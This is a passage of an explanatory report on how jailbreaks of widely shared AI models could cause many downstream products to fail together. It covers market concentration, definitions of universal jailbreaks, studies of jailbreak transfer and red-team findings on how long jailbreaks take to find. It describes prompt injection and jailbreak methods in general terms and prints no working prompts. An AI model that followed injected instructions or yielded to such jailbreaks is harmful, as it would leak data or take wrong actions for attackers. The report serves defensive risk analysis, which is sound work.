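# Systemic risk from jailbreaks of widely shared AI models

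## How one AI model comes to sit under thousands of products

A foundation model is a large AI model that a company trains once and that many different products then use. Few organisations have the chips, data and engineers needed to train one, so most businesses that want AI in a product use somebody else's model. The company that trains the model, and serves it or releases its files, is the provider. A company that builds on the model is a product maker, and the chat assistant, coding tool or adapted model it builds is a downstream product. Businesses that rely on the model often buy a downstream product rather than build one. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), in a yearly survey by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, estimated that American enterprises bought 76% of their AI applications ready-made in 2025, up from 53% in 2024. A firm that buys five such products may depend on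 the same model for all of them without having chosen it.

Providers train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons or with breaking into computers, and add other safeguards around them. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that makes its safeguards fail. If thousands of products use the same model, a jailbreak that works in one may work in many. Judging whether this is a systemic risk or a widespread nuisance starts with how the products connect to the model.

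### One request, there and back

When a traveller asks an airline's chat assistant to move a flight, the airline's software combines the question with standing instructions that the traveller cannot see, the booking record, the earlier conversation and the results of any tools the assistant has used. It then sends the combined text to the model. The airline, which is the product maker here, may also run a filter at this stage. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) divides an AI service into five layers, and this one, which it calls context assembly, belongs to the product maker.

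The assembled text then goes to the provider's gateway, which checks who is calling, applies rate limits and content policies, and counts tokens, the fragments of words by which providers bill. The content checking can be done by classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests or answers they classify as harmful. A serving engine then batches the request with those of other customers and runs them on shared chips. Refusal training takes effect only when the model produces its answer, because that training shaped the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up. The answer may pass through a second classifier and another of the airline's filters before it appears on the traveller's screen or triggers an action such as the rebooking.

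Other companies often stand between a model's developer and the products that use it. A cloud company may host the model under licence, and resellers and routing platforms pass traffic along. Zhou and colleagues point out that a reseller's customers need extra technical tools to verify which model is answering. Large companies seem to need these go-betweens less than they did. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a survey of 100 executives of very large firms, conducted for the investor Andreessen Horowitz. About 80% were comfortable using models hosted by the AI labs themselves, up from about 40% in March 2024.

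Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that each party can generally see and control only the parts of the system it manages. The traveller sees a question and an answer. The airline also sees its own instructions, but it cannot see the weights or how the provider has tuned its classifiers. The provider can see the text of every request that reaches its gateway, but very little of what happens to the answer afterwards. The provider is therefore best placed to notice one jailbreak arriving from forty different products, while each product maker is best placed to know what the jailbreak did in its own product. If a cloud company hosts the model, it may take over part of the provider's view.

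The layers a product maker adds around a model can change the outcome of a jailbreak considerably. Neumann and Singh describe a hypothetical workplace support chatbot. An employee writes of feeling overwhelmed, a database adds recent messages about deadlines, a third-party service classifies the case as a crisis, and a model then writes a therapeutic reply while the company files a formal report. The example illustrates how components can amplify or dampen one another. Two products built on the same model may therefore not fail in the same way, or at all, when faced with the same jailbreak. Public evidence on how well these layers work in live products is limited. Zhou and colleagues coded 120 studies of AI services and found that researchers tested defences on production services at less than half the rate at which they tested attacks.

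A model's output used to be mostly text on a screen, but increasingly it is an action. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* covers a year of traffic on a platform that connects developers to models from dozens of labs. Accounts that behaved like agents, meaning software in which a model carries out many steps with tools and little supervision, accounted for 19% of the platform's tokens in December 2025 and 79% by November 2026. In October 2026, these accounts used a tool in 80% of their requests, compared with 1% for accounts that behaved like humans.

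### Calling, downloading and adapting a model

The airline in the example uses a hosted model. The weights stay with the provider or a licensed cloud, and the airline sends each request over the internet. The provider can change the model or its classifiers for every customer, and it can cut off an account.

A product maker can instead run an open-weight model, whose files anyone may download. The provider cannot change or recall downloaded files, and they come without its classifiers and account monitoring, so the product maker must set up its own equivalents if it wants them. A product maker can also rent access to an open model hosted by a third company. The number of companies serving models through OpenRouter grew from 78 to 131 in a year, and several often compete to serve the same model. The same model can therefore have quite different safeguards depending on who runs it.

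The remaining way is to run a changed copy. Some firms train an open model further on their own material. Others distil, which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one. Menlo's 2026 survey, as summarised in the Chinese news report *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (观察者网, 2026), found that 10% of AI developers did further training of this kind, up from 6% a year earlier, and that 91% of those relied on outside partners to do it. Distillation can also happen without permission. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) cites federal findings that major Chinese developers harvested the outputs of American models through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. If so, some models derive from another model that no documentation lists.

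Product makers write their own instructions and filters in all three arrangements. The other layers change hands:

| | Hosted model | Downloaded weights | Adapted or distilled copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs classifiers and account monitoring | Provider or licensed cloud | Product maker or its host, if anyone | Product maker or its host, if anyone |
| Who can change the weights in use | Provider | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy |
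| Who can see the requests | Product maker, provider, any go-between | Product maker and its host | Product maker and its host |
| Who knows which model is underneath | Provider, and usually the product maker | Product maker | Sometimes only the firm that did the training |

### Jailbreaks and their neighbours

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, trying to make the model do things the provider has promised it will refuse. In prompt injection, the user is innocent, and a third party hides hostile instructions in material the model takes in, such as a web page, an email or a tool's output. The attacker can then make the user's assistant leak data or do the wrong task.

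Jailbreaks and prompt injections exploit the same weakness. The product maker's instructions, the user's request and the retrieved web page all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and Zhou and colleagues note that nothing in current models enforces the difference between them. An attacker can combine the two by hiding text in a document to redirect the model and defeat its safeguards. The two attacks differ in who gets hurt and who could have noticed. A user who jailbreaks a model has what they wanted and won't complain, whereas the victim of an injection has a reason to.

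An engineer can usually fix an ordinary software flaw by finding the faulty lines of code, correcting them and testing the correction. A jailbreak exploits behaviour that training spread across the model's weights, so there are no faulty lines to correct. Because a model's answers vary between attempts, the same jailbreak may work only some of the time, so researchers report success rates. Jailbreaks also vary in breadth, from narrow ones that unlock a single kind of request to universal ones that unlock a wide range.

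An outage is the easiest of the four to recognise, because the service stops and everyone who depends on it notices within minutes. During a jailbreak, the service keeps working normally for everyone else. An outage at a provider therefore shows fairly well which products share a hosted model, but it is a poor guide to how much harm a jailbreak would do to them.

Open weights complicate the definition somewhat. Someone who only wants harmful help from an open model does not need a jailbreak, because they can download the model and remove its safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the computing cost of doing this to a leading Chinese model at a few thousand dollars. Jailbreaking an open model matters mainly when another company is running it with that company's data and tools attached.

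### How few models, and how anyone would know

Accounts of the AI market often repeat that three providers take 88% of business spending on models. The figure comes from a December 2025 Menlo Ventures report by Tully and colleagues, who estimated Anthropic's share at 40%, OpenAI's at 27% and Google's at 21%. They surveyed 495 decision-makers at American enterprises, asked what share of their AI work ran on each model, weighted the replies by deployment size and checked the results against public financial reports. The percentages are estimates of spending, although the report's text calls them usage. Menlo Ventures invests in Anthropic, the company it ranked first.

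The number is also out of date. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), published in November, put Anthropic at 55%, OpenAI at 31% and Google at 9%, a total of 95% for the same three companies.

A common measure of concentration for shares like these is the index H, the sum of the squared shares. It runs from near 0, when use is spread over many small suppliers, to 1, when one supplier has all of it. Menlo's 2025 shares give 0.40² + 0.27² + 0.21², or about 0.28, and the 2026 shares give about 0.41. The smaller providers add very little to either figure. These values are equivalent to a market of about three and a half equal providers in 2025 and about two and a half in 2026. Most of the change came from Google's decline and Anthropic's rise.

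These figures measure each provider's share of spending, but the risk from jailbreaks depends on the share of products built on each model. Every large provider sells several models. If each provider's business were split evenly between two models, H would fall by half, to about 0.2. Whether that split offers any protection depends on whether models from the same provider resist the same jailbreaks, which is an empirical question.

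Other sources disagree about which company leads. Wang and colleagues, whose firm is an investor in OpenAI, put OpenAI's share of spending at about 56% in January 2026. Each investor found that a company it had invested in was ahead. The samples explain at least part of the gap, since Wang and colleagues polled very large companies and left out AI coding startups, which buy heavily from Anthropic. Payment records are less open to this kind of bias. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* uses payments that American businesses make through Ramp, a corporate spending platform. It shows 43.8% of them paying Anthropic in August 2026 and 39.8% paying OpenAI. A business can pay both companies, so those figures are not market shares. But all of these sources put the same few American companies at the top of business spending.

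Of the firms that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 81% used or were testing three or more families of models, up from 68% less than a year before. This variety helps a company switch when one model fails, but it does much less to protect the economy as a whole if every company uses the same three families.

Open models have a much larger share of the market by usage than by spending. Menlo Ventures put them at 4% of enterprise spending on models but 19% of usage. On OpenRouter, open-weight models carried 78% of tokens in the week of November 23, 2026, while closed models took nearly three-quarters of the money. OpenRouter is only one platform (and another Menlo investment), and its token counts are inflated because agents send the same material back to the model at every step. Its customers are probably not typical either, since Ramp found that only 6.4% of businesses that buy AI use the routing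 platforms through which it tracks open models.

A worse problem with spending figures is that they miss models downloaded for free. Airbnb and DoorDash told congressional investigators that they had paid Chinese developers nothing, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), a wire story on the House committees' report. Yet Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. Its Chinese models help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one of them summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls daily. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families and estimated that replacing one of them, which was embedded in a larger system, could take six months.

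These cases come from the report that the Republican chairs of the two committees released on November 20, 2026, after a seven-month investigation. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), a news story for The Record, lists customer assistance, coding and taking inventory among the uses at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The three companies were picked for an inquiry into Chinese influence, so they can't show how common the practice is. Menlo's survey gives a rough measure. It found that Chinese models took 89% of American enterprise spending on open models in 2026, and that Moonshot's Kimi alone took 61%. A year earlier, Tully and colleagues had put Chinese models at roughly 10% of enterprise open-model use. Such a large swing in ten months is a reason for some caution about the exact figures, though the direction fits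 what the companies told Congress.

The derivatives of the main open models are even harder to count. Public model libraries can count the versions that people upload and label, but not the copies running privately inside companies. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Its proposed remedies include an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Until product makers keep such lists, any estimate of H for open models is a guess, and a firm might not learn that it shares a model with its competitors until the same jailbreak affects them all.

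### Two meanings of systemic risk

In finance, systemic risk is the danger that trouble in one place brings down a whole system through the connections between its parts. When one bank fails, the banks that lent to it can fail too. Many banks can also hold the same asset and all lose money when its price drops, even if none of them owes the others anything. A shared AI model is more like the second case.

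European law defines systemic risk differently. Article 3(65) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, ties it to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, because of either the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, and must be one "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain". A model that could help somebody make a biological weapon would raise a systemic risk in this sense because of that capability, even if no second product failed. Providers' legal duties follow from this definition.

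The rest of this report uses "systemic risk" in its financial sense. A jailbreak of a shared model poses a systemic risk when it makes many downstream products fail together and this does more harm than the same failures would do separately. For example, if a jailbreak works on two hundred agents that can issue refunds, and attackers use it on all of them in one weekend, the companies compete for the same few security specialists and wait on the same provider. Each then loses more than it would have if it had been attacked alone. A jailbreak that gets rude poems out of ten thousand shopping assistants reaches far more products but doesn't pose a systemic risk, because each company suffers only the small embarrassment it would have suffered alone.

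## When a jailbreak works on other requests, other models and other products

A jailbreak that works on one refund agent costs one company some money, but it might also work on two hundred others. Jailbreaks that work widely are usually called "universal", a word people use for at least four different properties. A jailbreak may work on many kinds of harmful request, on models other than the one it was found on, on later versions of the same model, or in many products that use the same model. It can have any one of these properties without the others.

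The term "universal" is clearest when it describes only jailbreaks that work across a wide range of requests. A jailbreak transfers if it works on another model, persists if it still works after the provider updates the model, and has reach if it works in many products that use the same model.

### Some hard cases

A jailbreak can pose a systemic risk even if it doesn't transfer to other models. Suppose a jailbreak is fully universal, so that it gets one model to comply with any request it would normally refuse, but it works on no other model. If two in five products are built on that model, attackers can try the jailbreak on all of them. The main mitigating factor is that only one provider has to fix the problem, and if the model is hosted, the provider can fix it for every customer.

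Now suppose a jailbreak gets every leading model to help with one kind of payment fraud and nothing else. Few people would call it universal, but a company can't avoid it by switching to another leading model. Each provider has to fix the problem separately, and nobody can fix the copies of open models that people have already downloaded. If thousands of agents can carry out that fraud, this narrow jailbreak could do more damage than the broad one.

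Breadth still matters because products do different jobs. A jailbreak that works only on refund requests is useless against a coding assistant, while a universal one covers requests that attackers might want to make of nearly every product built on the model. But we can't tell from breadth alone how many products are exposed.

A jailbreak that works on a model can also fail in every product built on it. With direct access to a model, a developer controls parts of the input that a customer using an airline's chatbot does not, so a jailbreak that needs this control may fail in the chatbot. Other jailbreaks work in a product but fail in the provider's own application, because the product reaches the model through an interface with fewer safeguards.

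The importance of transfer also depends on what the attacker wants. Someone seeking help with a weapon can use any model that is weak enough, while someone who wants to steal from a particular company through its refund agent has to break the model that agent uses. Transfer matters much more to the thief, and the thief's kind of attack is what makes products fail together.

### What testers count as universal

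The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has described universal jailbreaks in three ways. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, defines them as attacks that work across a range of malicious requests on a given model. The institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* uses a stricter definition, which refers to a range of *categories* of harmful request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's testing, Davies described jailbreaks that let users carry out harmful processes needing many exchanges with the model. He excluded cases where someone gets a model to say one toxic thing and posts it online.

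In its July 2026 safety report on the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each one. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of seven models for the research organisation FAR.AI, instead counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks.

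The definitions agree about the jailbreak that unlocks everything on one model, and disagree about narrower ones:

| Definition | Everything, on one model | One task, on every model | All chemical-weapons requests, on one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute's report: a range of requests | Universal | Not universal | Probably universal |
| UK institute's web summary: a range of categories | Universal | Not universal | Not universal |
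| Davies: processes that need many exchanges | Universal | Universal, if the task needs many exchanges | Universal |
| OpenAI: many requests without redesign | Universal | Not universal | Probably universal |
| Timm and colleagues: over 75% in one area | Universal | Not universal | Universal |

None of the five requires a jailbreak to work on a second model, a later version or a downstream product. By itself, then, news of a universal jailbreak means only that it works on a wide range of requests to one model.

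Other people can check a numerical threshold, but it produces some odd results near the cutoff. Under FAR.AI's rule, a jailbreak that succeeds on 80% of chemical requests and nothing else is universal, while one that succeeds on 70% of requests in all five areas isn't. The label also covers jailbreaks that vary widely in scope. Those that Timm and colleagues assembled at random from known techniques mostly passed the threshold in a single area, while many of those an experienced tester assembled passed it in three or more.

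If anything, their counts of successful jailbreaks are probably too low. They used AI systems to grade the answers and compared the grades with human judgments on 600 examples. The AI graders wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes.

OpenAI also checked whether the jailbroken model could still do difficult work, which the other definitions leave out. The company used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, then tested the best one on a set of long cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of them, against 83.6% for the same model without the jailbreak, so it lost almost no ability. With the safeguards on, the same jailbreak had a success rate of 10.0% at first and 0% after OpenAI made changes. The safeguards around a model can therefore matter more than whether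 the model itself can be jailbroken.

### Later versions, and products on the same model

Providers now routinely test whether earlier jailbreaks still work on new models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes testing the company's next model, GPT-6 Astra, against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) repeats the commitment for the model's release in September. On OpenAI's own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but about one request in twelve still got past Astra's refusals. Classifiers might have stopped some of those.

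An update can also help in one area but not in others. Timm and colleagues tested Grok 4.3 and its successor, Grok 4.5, with jailbreaks assembled by their expert. The number that were universal for biological requests fell from ten to none, but in each of the other four areas the number stayed about the same or rose. These totals don't show whether the same jailbreaks survived the update or new ones replaced them.

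The idea behind a jailbreak seems to keep working for longer than its exact wording. Timm and colleagues expected word-for-word copies of public jailbreaks to do badly, since providers patch the ones that circulate widely, so they used public sources to find mechanisms and wrote a new version of each. If they are right, a provider can make a particular text fail everywhere its model is hosted, but attackers who understand why it worked may soon have another.

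Reach is the property with the least evidence. Timm and colleagues sent their requests directly to the providers' programming interfaces rather than through a product. OpenAI gave its outside testers an interface that mirrors its own product. Neither setup shows how often a jailbreak that works in an airline's assistant would also work in a bank's, which has different instructions and filters. For now, results on the bare model are best read as a rough estimate of what could happen in products with few safeguards of their own.

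### Why a jailbreak found on one model works on another

Zou and colleagues (2023) automated the search for jailbreaks, which gave researchers a strong reason to study transfer. Their method needs access to the target model's weights, so an attacker can't run it directly on a closed model. But the attacker can prepare a jailbreak on an open model and then try it on a closed one. If that works reliably, keeping the closed model's weights secret offers little protection.

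Jailbreaks developed on one model turned out not to work reliably on others. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) reported this in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, as did Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) in *Failures to find transferable image jailbreaks between vision-language models*, which studied image jailbreaks against models that read both pictures and text. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, cite both papers and describe transfer as inconsistent and hard to predict, especially against models with heavy safety training. They investigate what distinguishes the cases where jailbreaks do transfer.

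They tested 20 open-weight models from three families, Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters (individual weights). They applied 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which made 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from every model, about two million in all. An AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much real help it gave with the request. The average of the ten scores is the jailbreak's strength on that model, and the highest determines whether the jailbreak succeeded, with 0.5 as the threshold.

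They then measured how alike the models are on the inside. A language model turns each prompt into a long list of numbers, its internal representation of the text, and prompts that the model treats as related end up close together. Angell and colleagues gave every model the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded, for each prompt, which 100 others lay nearest. If G is the set of all these neighbour links in one model and G′ the set in another, the similarity of the two models is

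similarity = |G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|

This is the number of links the two models share, divided by the number that appear in either. Two models that agree on half of each prompt's 100 neighbours score only 0.33, because they share 50 of 150 distinct links per prompt. Few pairs of models in the study scored above 0.5.

To relate similarity to transfer, Angell and colleagues measured how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicts its success on another. They used a measure called AUROC. Given one jailbreak that succeeds on the second model and one that fails there, the AUROC is the chance that the successful one was stronger on the first model. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect prediction.

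No pair of very similar models had a low AUROC, but some dissimilar pairs had a high one. Similarity therefore seems sufficient but not necessary for shared weakness. Choosing a model that works very differently inside might help, but it isn't guaranteed to.

The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, and Angell and colleagues take this as a sign that it strengthens with scale. But extrapolating far from this result would be unwise.

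Only six of the 20 models are that large, and three of them are successive 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama. The AUROC also measures how well jailbreak success can be predicted, not how often jailbreaks succeed. If only a handful of the 10,329 prompts work on a well-defended model, its AUROC can still be high, as long as those prompts were strong against other models.

Angell and colleagues also raised the similarity between two models by training one on the other's answers to harmless questions, and jailbreaks then transferred better between them. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in every hundred to about 59. This is their best evidence that similarity causes transfer rather than merely accompanying it. They conclude that jailbreaks exploit something in how models represent text in general, rather than gaps left by one company's safety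 training.

### What a second training run changes

The models in that study differ in maker, data, size and safety training, so it can't show which of these differences produces shared weak points. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, changed them one at a time. They started from a public collection of models with one billion parameters. Its makers had prepared 25 data recipes, each a different selection of training text, and trained a model on each recipe three times, for a total of 75 pretraining runs. The three runs on each recipe differ only in the random seed, which sets the model's starting weights and the order of the training text. Chang and colleagues then made two versions of each model using the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each version, which produced 150 models.

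They then collected 20 answers from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, nearly ten million answers in total, and recorded how often each prompt got past the model's refusals. For each pair of models, they calculated the correlation r between these rates across prompts. Twenty answers give only a noisy estimate of a rate, so even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. To correct for this, they divided r by √(ρ₁ρ₂), where ρ₁ and ρ₂ measure how closely each model's rates from one half of its answers match its rates from the other half.

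| | Same pretraining run | Same data, different run | Different data and run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the prompts that break each model | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
| How well one model's most effective tenth of prompts works on the other (1 = equally well) | 0.994 | 0.931 | 0.919 |
| Chance that a prompt that works at least 90% of the time on one model does so on the other | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |

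Most of the difference comes from the pretraining run. Training the model again on the same text lowers the correlation by 0.173, and changing the text as well lowers it by only another 0.032. The same order held in all 25 data recipes. The seed matters less than one might expect. When Chang and colleagues repeated one run from its original seed on their own machines, the new models correlated with the old ones and with each other at 0.844, because tiny variations in how graphics chips do arithmetic changed the course of training.

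Data affected how often a model breaks, as opposed to which prompts break it. The recipe accounted for about 49% of the variation in the overall rate, the pretraining run for 32%, and the order of the safety examples for the remaining 19%.

One part of the test used 91 attack templates, each combined with several harmful requests. The template that worked best on one model was also the best on a second model in 67% of pairs when both models came from the same run, but in only 27% when they came from different runs of the same data. Yet one model's most effective prompts work about 93% as often on a model from another run, as the second row of the table shows. This is possible because many jailbreaks are nearly as good as the best one, so a small change in success rates can reorder the top of the list while the jailbreaks near the top mostly stay effective.

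For a defender, the reordering matters most. A provider that retrains its model and re-tests only last year's worst jailbreak may miss this year's, and a ranking of attacks measured on one model is a poor guide to another. The 93% matters more to an attacker, who needs only one jailbreak that works. Suppose each jailbreak that is reliable on one model has a 61% chance of being reliable on the next. If failures were independent, an attacker with three such jailbreaks would have about a 94% chance (1 − 0.39³) that at least one is reliable on the next model. The failures surely aren't entirely independent, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 61%. Separate training runs offer some protection against a single fixed jailbreak, but much less against an attacker who has several.

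The 93% somewhat overstates the attacker's advantage. The average prompt got past these models 53% of the time, according to the study's automatic judge. Two models with no weak points in common would therefore have scored at least 53% on the same measure, rather than zero.

The pattern of prompts that break a model can identify the pretraining run it came from. Using all the prompts, Chang and colleagues matched each of 75 models to its partner from the same run, and with 50 randomly chosen prompts they succeeded 98% of the time. An auditor might one day use something similar to discover that two products share a model when nobody has documented which models they use. So far the method has worked only where the two copies had the same safety training in a different order, which is a much smaller change than a firm makes when it trains a model on its own material.

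The study shows fairly conclusively that small models can share data and safety training without sharing all the same weak points. The gap between same-run and different-run pairs appeared at 150 million, 300 million and one billion parameters, and again when Chang and colleagues replaced the safety data. It is hard to judge how much of this applies to frontier models, the most capable ones. A billion parameters is tiny by current standards, and the study's models had no classifiers around them and refused far less often than a leading hosted model does.

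The judge is another weakness, because it measured whether a model refused, not whether it gave useful help. Angell and colleagues found that counting every non-refusal as a success overestimates transfer, and Chang and colleagues' own audit suggests that the true average rate was nearer 28% than 53%. The same-run pairs still agreed more closely in labels that two of the researchers wrote for four of the models, so the main result probably doesn't depend on the judge.

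The correlations shouldn't be applied to competing companies' models. All 150 models had the same design and safety training, whereas rival providers differ in both, so the correlation between their models' weak points should be lower than 0.779. If larger models represent text in more similar ways, that would raise the correlation. It isn't possible to tell from models of this size which effect is stronger, and repeating the experiment on large ones would be expensive. Chang and colleagues cite seven-billion-parameter runs that took about 15,000 GPU-hours each.

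The results do help in assessing concentration, specifically how much protection a provider's customers get from being spread across several of its models. Separate pretraining runs would give them some, but sibling models often share safeguards as well. OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, have the same two-stage monitoring design, and the second stage is an AI system that reviews flagged conversations for all of them. A jailbreak that gets past that reviewer removes a barrier on all three. Counting the siblings as fully separate models, which would halve H, therefore overstates the protection.

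### How long a universal jailbreak takes to find

The UK AI Security Institute has the longest public record of attempts to break leading models, and it measures difficulty in hours of expert work. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the record as two years of testing. By December 2025, the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

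For biological misuse requests, testers took 10 minutes to find a jailbreak for one model released in 2024–2025 and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The jailbreaks worked 98% and 89% of the time respectively. The fortyfold increase is real progress, but the first search was short partly because the testers used an attack that was already public, whereas the later model required a new one. Davies, who presented these results on December 1, 2025, called time a "pretty rough metric".

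Defences were also uneven in other comparisons from the same record. For biological requests, one recent model took about 30 minutes to break and another, from a different provider, took about five hours. On a single model, finding a jailbreak took five hours for biological requests and 10 minutes for another category. An open-weight model took 20 minutes. More capable models were barely harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their safeguards.

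The institute's later results, from mid-2026, concern cyberattacks. It tested GPT-5.6 over several rounds and found universal jailbreaks in each one. Many took only hours to develop, and some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Unlike real attackers, the testers could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the monitoring system's reasoning and verdicts during testing. OpenAI worked to block each reported jailbreak between rounds, and the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. These times can't be compared with the 2025 figure of seven hours to show a trend, because the subject and the testers' access were different.

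In the same month, Timm and colleagues tried 1,500 jailbreaks built mostly from public techniques on GPT-5.6 Sol and found none that was universal. The two results are consistent because these jailbreaks were fixed, while the institute's experts could keep adjusting theirs to the model's responses. A skilled team can break a model within a day even if it is hard to break with existing jailbreaks.

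All these times are for searches on one model, so they measure an attacker's effort accurately only if the attacker has to search on that model. Someone who can find a jailbreak on an open model in 20 minutes and then use it on a hosted one avoids the five-hour search. The most important question here is how often this works against the best-defended models, and the FAR.AI results suggest that it rarely does for fixed jailbreaks made from public techniques. Attackers have better odds against less well-defended models. In the same test, several techniques raised success rates on both Grok and Gemini in every area that Timm and colleagues tried.

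## The monoculture argument in computer security and its critics

People in computer security were arguing about widely shared weaknesses long before anyone jailbroke a language model. In September 2003, seven specialists published *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a report on the dangers of Microsoft's dominance. They described the world's Windows computers as a monoculture, a population of systems so alike that one attack works on most of them. They compared it with farming, where the usual cautionary example is the Irish potato famine, in which rot killed the single variety that Irish farmers had planted. The report's publisher, a trade association, had spoken out against Microsoft during the company's American antitrust case. Daniel Geer, the lead author, lost his job at a consulting company after the report came out, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft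 Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

The publisher's interests are a reason to read the report carefully, but the argument stands or falls on four premises:

1. Systems that share a component share its flaws.
2. Attackers reuse whatever works.
3. Losses that fall together do more damage than the same losses spread out.
4. More variety would reduce the losses that fall together, at a cost people could bear.

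Most critics went after the last of these, but the others matter just as much for AI models.

### Do identical systems share their flaws?

Geer and colleagues cited an industry estimate that Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. A flaw in Windows was therefore a flaw in nearly every home computer, and someone writing a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) could safely assume that most of its targets ran Windows. *Risks of Monoculture* (Stamp, 2004), a column in Communications of the ACM, gives the example of Blaster, a worm that used one Windows flaw to infect more than 1.4 million systems in less than a month.

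Marcus Ranum, a security specialist who rejected the report in 2003, pointed out that computers running the same software still differ from one another. Bruce Schneier, one of the report's seven authors, came to agree. The two revisited the debate in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, where Schneier (2010) lists the differences: firewalls, antivirus programs, settings, and how recently the computers were updated. He estimates that the Storm worm reached between 1 million and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, or at most 1%.

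That is a good objection to the claim that everything fails at once, but a weaker one to the claim that shared software makes very large losses possible, since ten million infected computers is still a very large loss. Most of the machines that escaped were also ones that somebody maintained, and Geer and colleagues had argued that the danger was growing fastest among ordinary users, who mostly don't maintain theirs.

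Products built on one AI model differ in much the same way. One airline's assistant has a strict filter and can only answer questions, while another has no filter and can issue refunds. If such differences protected 99 products in a hundred, as they seem to have done with Storm, a jailbreak of the shared model would be a minor problem. No estimate like Schneier's exists for AI products, because researchers have tested so few defences on live services.

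### Do attackers go where the users are?

Worm writers and jailbreak writers both put much more work into finding a flaw than into reusing it. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology blog, gives two reasons why common products suffer more from malicious software than rare ones. Common products are more attractive targets, and an infection spreads through them faster because each attempt to infect a new machine is more likely to reach one running the targeted software. The blog calls the extra risk the "monoculture penalty".

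An analyst named Gartenberg disagreed, telling InternetNews in *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* that "monoculture has nothing to do with it." He said that any popular system draws attackers, and that Macintosh users regularly had virus trouble in the early 1990s, when Apple's market share was in double digits.

He was right that moving everybody from Windows to the Macintosh would have moved the attackers too. But his example depends on attackers choosing their targets by popularity, which is the premise in question. If users were spread across many systems, attackers would gain less from each attack. The same is true of AI models. An expert who spends seven hours finding a jailbreak gains much more if it works on two hundred refund agents than if it works on three.

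### Are losses worse when they fall together?

Geer and colleagues thought an attack could threaten a whole society only by hitting something unique and indispensable, such as the computer that handles emergency calls, or by cascading from machine to machine. A country can protect a few unique systems by concentrating money and staff on them, but it can't do that for every office computer.

Spare equipment, which engineers call redundancy, doesn't help much against a cascade. A second server protects a company from a random breakdown because both are unlikely to fail on the same day. But if both have the same flaw, an attack that reaches one can reach the other. Geer and colleagues contrasted redundancy with diversification, which means using machines that fail for different reasons. In *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), a pair of short opposing pieces, Geer dismissed every security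 incident that was neither an attack on a unique target nor a cascade as "a private tragedy". His distinction is nearly the same as the one between a systemic risk and a widespread nuisance.

The report's evidence for this premise is thin. It quotes a security firm's estimate that malicious software did up to $107 billion of damage worldwide in 2003, with nearly $30 billion of it from one worm, SoBig. Estimates of this kind are hard to check, and even if these figures are right, they are only totals, so they aren't evidence that the same losses would have hurt less if they had arrived separately.

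However, Schneier notes that large outbreaks stay limited partly because the network lets people develop and distribute patches and antivirus updates quickly. Ten thousand victims of the same attack can all use one fix, instead of each needing a different one. So joint losses are worse when the victims compete for scarce help or depend on one another, but they may be easier to deal with when one repair works for everybody. Both can apply to the same jailbreak. The provider's fix helps every customer, but each customer still has to work out what its own agents did.

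### What variety costs, and how much of it one can buy

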